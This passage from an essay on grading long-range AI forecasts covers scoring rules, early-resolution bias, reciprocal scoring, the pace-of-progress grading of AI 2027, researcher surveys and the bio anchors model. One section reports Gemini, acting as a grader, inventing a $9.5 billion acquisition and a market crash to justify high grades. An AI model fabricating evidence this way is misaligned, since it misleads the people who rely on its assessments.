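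There are also too few predictions for most of the comparisons readers would like to make. Each edition has between six and ten graded predictions. Even with ten, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so the differences between yearly scores, which range from 44% to 75% with half credit included, could easily be luck. The report concludes that its authors are better at predicting technology than deals and governments. They scored 75% on industry and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, but geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each. The topic table also covers 57 predictions, two fewer than the total for the same period.

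The report found that its failed predictions were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The authors marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A hit rate counts a prediction that comes true three years late the same as one that never comes true. If the authors had given a probability distribution over dates, the CRPS would have distinguished these cases while still penalising them for expecting the event too soon.

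### Who should do the grading

The State of AI Report advises readers to treat its partial grades with "appropriate suspicion", because its authors award the grades themselves. Self-graders can also be lazy without meaning to flatter themselves. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives a probable D to a prediction that a post written by AI would become popular on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Its author had seen no such post but admitted to not having looked very hard. Someone who doesn't search will tend to conclude that an event didn't happen, which lowers the grade of a forecaster who predicted the event and raises the grade of one who predicted it wouldn't happen.

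An outside grader solves only part of the problem, since outsiders have opinions too. It helps if they list in advance the conditions under which they would change their grades. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the AI forecasts of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, includes such a list.

AI can cheaply grade predictions that no person would have time to grade. In *HN Time Capsule*, Karpathy (2025) used a version of ChatGPT to grade a month of ten-year-old discussions from the technology forum Hacker News. Grading the comments on 930 articles cost about $60. This method could also suit the Oxide and Friends archive, which has many predictions and few graders.

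AI assistants can also make things up when they grade forecasts. In December 2025, the newsletter writer dantaylorwatt asked three of them to grade the same 16 predictions for *AI predictions 2025 report card*. ChatGPT gave 6 out of 10 overall, Claude 6.8 and Gemini 8. For the prediction that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up, ChatGPT gave 1 and Claude 0, but Gemini gave 10, citing a $9.5 billion purchase by Microsoft of a company called Synapse AI that never took place. Gemini also invented a market crash to justify a 9 for the prediction that the AI investment bubble would start to deflate. When challenged, it replied that its search results had stopped in August and that it had extrapolated the rest of the year. Replacing those two grades with the writer's own would lower Gemini's average from 7.9 to 7.0.

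The writer's overall grade was 6.8, the same as Claude's, but the writer's 16 individual grades average only 6.1. The comments beside those grades respond to what the assistants said, so the writer had evidently read the assistants' verdicts first. Newer models may make things up less, but a grader who reads a verdict first will still drift towards it, as forecasters drift towards last year's number.

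If a question needs more judgement than the typing question, an AI grader could collect the evidence and propose a ruling, with a source for every claim. A person who hasn't seen the forecaster's probability or the AI's ruling should then read the sources and decide. If the person's ruling differs from the AI's, the record should include the reason.

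## Judging a forecast before its date arrives

Someone deciding in 2028 whether to train as a programmer can't wait for the typing question to resolve in 2032. Nobody can score the forecast in 2028, but the forecaster can check whether events so far have followed the path it implied.

### The pace of progress

The AI Futures Project has twice done this for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The forecaster writes a detailed path, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving along the path and lengthens or shortens the remaining timeline to match. This speed, called the *pace of progress*, is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast as forecast.

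For example, the scenario had valuations of AI companies reaching $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't get there until October. Counting from April, that took about six months instead of two or three, so progress was between a third and a half as fast as forecast. With a benchmark, it is easier to compare gains. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, started at 72% and was forecast to reach 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.2 times the forecast pace.

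The same method works for the typing question. Suppose the forecaster expected the share of people typing code to order to fall by 8 points a year. The first two invented surveys found 28% and 17%, a fall of 11 points, so the pace is 1.4. If that pace continues, the share will reach 5% about two years after the first survey instead of almost three.

#### The grading of February 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared 15 numerical predictions with the state of AI at the end of 2025. Progress averaged 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep that one topic from counting for almost half the result, they averaged within each category first. This gave an overall pace between 58% and 66%, and they reported about 65%.

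Weighting could make that much difference. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power had an average pace of 100%. The other eight must then have averaged 53% to give an overall mean of 75%. If the five categories were weighted equally, with computing power at 100% and the other four at 53%, the average would be 62%.

The authors made the change because they are mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can measure capability directly. That is sensible, but fixing the weights when they published the scenario would have avoided any suspicion that they chose them to suit the result.

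They also had to decide which path to compare events with. The METR time horizon at 80% success was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. The paths are even further apart at the end of 2026, when one version of *AI 2027*'s speed implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks and another implies about a year.

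Revising the starting value can also change the pace. *AI 2027* included estimates of how much AI was speeding up software research. After publication, a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed some open-source programmers down, and the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. As an invented example, suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.2x in April to 1.4x in December, and the authors now think the true figures were 1.05x and 1.2x. The pace is zero if measured from the original 1.2x, because the speed-up in December was only 1.2x. Measured from the corrected 1.05x, the speed-up rose by 0.15 instead of the predicted 0.2, a pace of 75%.

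Their actual grade for this measure was 17%. One author told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that the grade was arguably unfairly harsh, since the speed-up had grown a good deal during 2025. But a lower starting point still makes the predicted date later, because AI has further to go.

The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but this is weaker evidence because some of those predictions were easy. For example, they acknowledge that their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

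#### The regrading of August 2026

Six months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at roughly 70–90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the grading had also changed. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. They also began estimating the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately.

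Removing old predictions makes sense for someone who wants to know the current pace, but it can also make the forecast look better. Suppose ten predictions have an average pace of 70%, and one of them, about a score on an old benchmark, has a pace of 20%. Dropping it raises the average to 76%, although nothing in the world has changed. Anyone who regrades a forecast under new rules should also publish the result under the old ones.

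Lifland and colleagues' biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, which they had measured with a survey that showed no increase. One of them wrote in a comment under their post that perhaps they should have left the survey result out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI advances. Leaving it out would have given earlier dates. Public awareness belongs in a grade for the scenario as a whole, but not in an estimate of when AI will reach a milestone.

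#### From pace to dates

The formula for rescaling a date is

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace.

The start date is April 2025, or 2025.25. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027, so the table rescales the beginning and end of that year.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Start of 2027 becomes | End of 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
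| 58% | February, lowest by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February, reported figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | February mean of single predictions; August central figure | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | February median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | August, highest | March 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates match the authors' own. In February they gave late 2027 to mid-2029 for a pace of 65%, and in August they gave mid-2027 for the Automated Coder at 75%. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which gives March 2028, consistent with his "early 2028". The same 15 predictions give 58% or 84% depending on the average used, and in February that choice moved the date by almost a year.

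The result also depends on the scenario date entered in the formula. The authors used the start of 2027 for the Automated Coder, but the scenario's "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. Entering March would move the result at 75% from August 2027 to November 2027. The earlier date is defensible because the superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.

The formula assumes the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. When they allowed for this in their model in February, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

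Even if *AI 2027* had matched events perfectly so far, that would be weak evidence about 2027. It describes fairly steady progress until early that year, then a sudden acceleration as AI takes over AI research. Someone who expects no acceleration could have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026, and evidence that both views predict equally well can't favour either. Its authors thought that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the acceleration would begin in 2027. Only old forecasts can show whether people who are accurate over two years are also accurate over six.

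### The bias from early resolutions

Grading only the yes-or-no questions that have already resolved favours whoever expected everything early, the same bias that affects arrival dates. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 30% chance of happening within six years, and any event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year. After two years, about 11% of them (1 − 0.7^(2/6)) will have happened. The other 89 questions will still be open, because those events have four more years to happen.

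All 11 resolved questions have therefore resolved yes. A forecaster who correctly gave each event 30% seems to have guessed far too low, with a Brier score of 0.49 on those 11. Someone who gave all 100 events 90% scores 0.01 on the same 11. After six years, when about 30 events have happened and 70 haven't, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.57.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this bias in data from Metaculus and describes it as a form of survivorship bias. On some questions it favours "no" instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so any resolution by 2025 had to be "no".

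Paleka and colleagues are concerned with researchers who test AI forecasters on old questions. If a test held in 2024 includes only questions that have already resolved, and one of them is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. A model with access to the test's date can infer this without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another could be inferred this way.

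Their remedy is to grade only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by now. For the 100 events, that means waiting six years. But forecasters who also gave a probability for each year can use an earlier cut-off, as with arrival dates, and check whether each of the 100 events had happened by the end of year two. The honest forecaster gave each event an 11% chance of happening by then, and about 11 did. Being able to grade early is the main practical reason to include yearly probabilities in a six-year forecast.

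The bias can return when someone sorts forecasts by horizon. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against grouping forecasts by how long the event actually took to happen, because the group that took less than a year will contain the events that came surprisingly early and the other group those that came surprisingly late. The study excluded 35 events to avoid this problem. A table of scores by horizon should therefore use the time left until the deadline, which everyone knew when the forecast was made.

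Forecasters may also exaggerate if early resolutions count for more, as with the question about Jensen Huang. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) cites a question on the site Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's probabilities changed over time roughly as they would if people were exploiting the scoring rule, though honest forecasts can also fall as a deadline approaches.

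### Calling a result early

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks, one easier and one harder, in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. She reviewed all ten as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
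| Playing games | Met: finished a Pokémon game | Not met |
| Organising events | Unclear: a child's birthday party | Not met: a wedding |
| Video | Not met, but close | Not met |
| Designing games | Probably met | Not met |
| Mathematics | Met: the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Ambiguous: a paper for a top journal |

The Olympiad forecast can be judged early because AI systems got perfect scores, and nothing later in the year can change that. The forecast about a journal paper is harder to judge. AI agents had answered more than a dozen open research questions, and Cotra was ready to count the forecast as met until several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mostly about the mathematics, but her forecast said "write a paper", so she called it ambiguous and "beaten in spirit".

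Cotra had two AI models help with the grading. On the birthday party, one answered that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it, and the other disagreed. One model also counted the short video as done at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for a specific example is an easy way to check any early "yes".

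Her overall impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't support this. If her probabilities were spread evenly over the rest of the year, about 3.8 tasks should have been done by mid-August (3.1 of the easier ones and 0.6 of the harder ones). Two had clearly been done, or five counting every doubtful case. Progress would look faster than forecast if she had expected most of the successes late in the year, as is likely when models keep improving, but she would have had to write that down in January. She was also cautious about drawing conclusions about bigger questions, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

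Cotra left the unmet tasks open, but Brooks called some of his predictions correct up to 18 months before their deadlines. Judging early that something won't happen is still a forecast, even if it looks safe. If a judge closes ten questions early and is 95% sure of each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will turn out wrong. It is better to publish the 95% estimate and leave the question open.

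Some questions can't be answered early, even with a "yes". If the share of people typing code to order is 3% in January 2030, a question about when it first falls below 5% can be answered. But the typing question can't be answered until January 2032, because the share could rise again by then.

#### Saying in advance what would reverse a verdict

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, makes predictions that run into the 2030s. In mid-2026, a two-year scorecard of the essay rated three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard also states what evidence would change each verdict.

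The grader rated wrong the prediction that open-source AI would fade and that American companies' secret methods would give them a lasting lead. The best open Chinese models were then only three to six months behind. The grader promised to change the verdict back to "open" if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Stating this condition in advance shows readers how firmly the grader holds the verdict and makes it harder to invent an excuse later for keeping or dropping it.

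The verdict still depends on how one reads the essay. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the best models would stay proprietary, he was right. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice to lock down AI laboratories depends on it. A grader can't settle a disagreement about what a prediction meant by listing conditions that would reverse the verdict.

"On track" is also a forecast rather than a result, and it would be more useful with a probability. Three predictions on track and one wrong do not amount to a 75% success rate. Two of the three concern trends in computing power and investment that were already under way in 2024. The predictions about AGI and an intelligence explosion, which matter most to the essay's argument, have no verdict yet.

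### Scoring against other people's judgement

Some forecasts can't be checked within a useful time, so researchers have tried scoring them against other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions earn the largest prizes.

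If forecasters are scored on how well they predict another group's median, and that group consists of careful people trying to find the right answer, their best strategy should be to try to find the right answer too. But this depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, 500 million is the only answer that can win the prize.

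The paper discusses several ways this can fail. Forecasters will copy any bias they expect in the other group, and they will leave out anything they know that the others probably don't. Large groups reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large groups don't help against a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

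In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten forecasting questions. Researchers randomly assigned them to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcome, or no accuracy score. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, reports that reciprocal scoring was slightly less accurate than ordinary scoring, but not significantly. People in the two scored groups spent the same amount of time and looked at the same number of sources, and both groups did better than the one without a score. The review adds that the set-up was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to true reciprocal scoring. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths. That study couldn't test accuracy because nobody can observe what would have happened without each policy.

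These results suggest that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder, but they don't show that a group's median forecast is accurate six years ahead. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such measures to supplement scores based on outcomes, not to replace them.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, also asked participants to predict each other's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper interprets this to mean that people who understand the other side's arguments plausibly tend to give lower risks. But people often assume that others think as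 they do, so if most participants gave low numbers, anyone with a low number would predict the group well without understanding anybody's arguments.

#### A vote on whether AGI exists

LEAP instead has a future panel decide what happened. One of its questions is whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as an AI on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the AI can cost no more than five times as much as paying a person to do the same work.

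No single benchmark could settle whether AGI has arrived, so a vote is a reasonable way to resolve the question. But panellists then have to forecast the vote as well as the technology. An expert might expect AGI in 2045 but expect a majority to recognise it only in 2050. The question also runs until 2100, while the institute plans to survey its panel for three years, so someone will have to decide who votes after that.

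#### Shares mistaken for probabilities

People can easily confuse a vote with the event it is supposed to judge. In an earlier LEAP question, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario in 2030, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress until readers objected.

Nobody can work out the probability of rapid progress from that share without knowing how an expert thinks the panel will vote in each case. These invented examples all give an expected share of 23%.

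| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 4% |
| 85% | 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. An expert in the middle row should say 23% if the penalty is the squared error, as it was here, but 10% if the penalty is the size of the error, because 10% is by far the more likely result. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some of the answers are therefore likely to be probabilities and others shares, and rewording the report cannot fix this.

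The institute had good reasons for asking about a vote. It can score the answers in 2030, and it can reward panellists for predicting their colleagues' votes correctly even if they would stubbornly call any progress rapid themselves. One critic suggested asking each expert for two probabilities, one that progress will be rapid and one that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. The first would show what experts believe, and the institute could score the second.

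#### What agreement can replace

A panel's vote can replace a missing measurement if the panel votes after the forecast's date, looks at evidence and applies a definition fixed in advance. A panel will settle the typing question if nobody runs the survey in the winter of 2032. Agreement between forecasters before the date can't replace the outcome, because it measures only how close their forecasts are to each other.

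In January 2026 the invented forecaster gave the typing question 30%, and the median of ten colleagues was 40%. A reciprocal score would penalise the ten-point gap however the question resolves. Giving 40% instead would improve the forecaster's Brier score for that year from 0.49 to 0.36 if the question resolves yes, but worsen it from 0.09 to 0.16 if it resolves no.

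## How past multi-year AI forecasts have turned out

Few clearly worded AI forecasts made five or six years ahead have come due. The best records come from a forecasting tournament, surveys of researchers, one scenario and one mathematical model. Most of these forecasters expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. Their forecasts of AI's effects were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

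### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, in four stages that rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, its review of the first results.

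The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test on long passages.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
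| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these were four yes-or-no events, the experts' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

Still, four surprises in the same direction are weaker evidence than they look, because one burst of progress in language models could have caused them all. The Olympiad question is also biased towards early wins. It was about the year in which AI would win gold, so it resolved by mid-2025 only because AI had won by then. Otherwise it would still be open and missing from the table. The benchmark questions don't have this bias, because a benchmark has a top score on any date, whether progress is fast or slow.

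The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000.

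Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

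### Two surveys, six years apart

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

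The research organisation Rethink Priorities published a grading of the 2016 answers in February 2023. The grader compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what laboratories had publicly achieved after six and a half, to allow for the extra year in the definition. The grader rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities and counted anything under 10% as 10%. The results below are calculated from the published list.

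| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is (6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 0.01) / 32, or 0.21. Before rounding, the researchers expected about nine tasks to be done, and ten were.

The grader then rescored the forecasts as if the researchers had expected everything later or sooner. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26 and dividing by 1.5 gave 0.29, both worse than the score for the original dates. The difference may be smaller, because applying the same rounding to the published list gives 0.24 and 0.25.

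The researchers were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would manage than which ones. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also predicts nine successes, would have scored 0.22. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The grader's rounding somewhat understates their skill. For example, they gave simple Python programming a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, and the grader counted that as 10% although AI had done it.

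Some of the longer forecasts have since come due. For 15 of the tasks, the median answer was ten years, or 2026. If the medians were well calibrated, AI should have done about half of these by then. It had done six by February 2023, so one or two more would be enough. For the hardest mathematical task, proving new theorems good enough for a top journal, the median was 2066, with a 10% chance by 2026. AI's results this year came right at the 10% date, though a strict judge might object that the task, as Rethink Priorities lists it, also includes coming up with the theorem.

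#### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. About 740 researchers answered, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the two surveys and judged the 2016 answers astonishingly good and the 2022 answers terrible. By his count, AI had done nine tasks earlier than the 2022 median forecasts and none later.

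That count is unfair to the 2022 group. Their earliest median was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no task could have been late yet. Any forecast graded before its date has the same bias towards early resolutions.

His other evidence is much stronger. The researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. Even if each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance, only about three should have been done by then. The researchers also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. A poker program had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, but the median forecast for when AI would win the World Series was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already achieved. But they did no better on five tasks that ChatGPT managed about three months later, which their median forecasts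 had put four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that the researchers chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem, regardless of the current date. If so, their dates should slide by six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Someone who answered "about six years" both times would look very accurate in the first survey and badly wrong in the second, despite using the same rule. If the researchers instead had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, their dates shouldn't move at all. The median slide was three years.

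Small changes in wording also moved the answers by decades. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but the median date for automating every occupation was 2138. A forecaster who slightly rewords a question from one year to the next could accidentally change the forecast by as much.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a third survey, from October 2023, in which 2,778 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060, almost the same as in 2016. The forecast hardly changed over those six years of rapid progress, but after ChatGPT's release it moved 13 years earlier.

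### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published his scenario *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model and ChatGPT had not been released. He described a plausible 2022, assumed it had happened, described 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities and didn't expect every detail to come true.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) selects and grades 35 predictions for the first three years. The post's totals don't match its yearly rows, which add up as follows.

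| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, as one would expect when each year's forecast builds on an imagined previous year. The grader also rated how hard each prediction was, and all the wrong ones were at least speculative when Kokotajlo made them. But the grader took only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and included vague claims such as "The hype is building".

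The main assessment of Kokotajlo's predictions for the last two years is his own, in an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that companies would stop competing on size alone and make models "run longer" before answering, in groups that check each other's work, which describes today's reasoning models and agents well. He expected agents that could browse the web and work for long periods in 2025, and useful AI assistants in 2026. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, but he says there are already billions.

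Kokotajlo got the route to agents wrong. In his essay, companies train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but companies actually trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He says he never worked out how expensive it would be for a model to process the images in a video game, or how little extra revenue it would bring.

Kokotajlo's largest mistake was to expect that a flood of AI propaganda and censorship would divide Americans until, by 2026, liberals and conservatives used separate technology. He concedes that he was probably wrong, but says the propaganda may be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing. A judge shouldn't give him credit for that possibility, because the separate technology would have been visible. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but most of them ran late and the shortage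 got worse.

Other events came earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had forecast mid-2024, and that AI beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, when he had forecast 2025. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, judges that Kokotajlo got almost everything right, but he isn't an outsider, because he helped to write *AI 2027*.

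### One bad input in the biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when AI would be able to transform the economy. It compared the computing power needed to train such an AI with the amount companies could afford each year. Nobody knew how much the AI would need, so Cotra based her estimates on biological comparisons, such as the computing done by a human brain. The model's median estimate was the early 2050s.

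Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares the model's inputs with later data. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, even though the forecast was made before the boom in data centres. The large error was in *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result. Growth in effective compute is the growth in computing multiplied by the growth in efficiency. In the table, the forecast for computing power is calculated from the other two.

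| Growth per year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a log scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Six years at the actual rate produces as much growth as 11 years at the forecast rate.

Cotra's main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3-fold, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark faster than they can make progress towards a broadly capable AI. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, because later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy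 ones such as the 2012 benchmark.

Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the input that had received the least work. The model also used single numbers rather than distributions for several inputs, so it understated the chance of an early date. Varying each input over its plausible range might have shown that algorithms deserved more work and that the anchors, which largely cancelled out, deserved less.

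When an analyst put the newer growth figures into a later version of the model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030. This doesn't prove that Cotra would have forecast 2030 with better data, because a modeller who gets a startling date may go back and question the other inputs. So far, data have contradicted only the model's inputs, as the 2050s forecast hasn't resolved. Alexander calls that forecast implausible because other forecasters now give earlier dates.

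### A one-year comparison

The AI 2025 survey shows how well similar forecasters do when forecasting only a year ahead. The website AI Digest collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half the respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

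| Measure | Latest figure given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; strong human solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
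| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right, with one too high and two too low. OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through the survey, which helped the respondents who answered later. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath beat earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, only weeks after they had made it.

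Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. On a log scale, about half of the error came from the starting figure, which was too low because it included an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The rest came from faster growth than expected. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the 3.4-fold growth that the median respondent expected would have raised it to about $22 billion.

Even within one year, a measure disappeared. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, but in April 2025 the company rewrote the rating system and dropped the persuasion category, so the question about persuasion could not be scored. AI Digest planned to call the question about biological and other weapons ambiguous, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. The median respondent had given that outcome a 30% chance.

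Cotra, who came third, forecast revenue of $17 billion, an underestimate about as bad as the group's. Unlike the group, Cotra was also too optimistic about almost every benchmark, according to a review on Planned Obsolescence. Cotra expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 174 by November.

### LEAP and the Millennium Prize

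The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems that were unsolved in 2000, when a $1 million prize was offered for each. Until this year, people had solved only one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the other six or substantially help solve one. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

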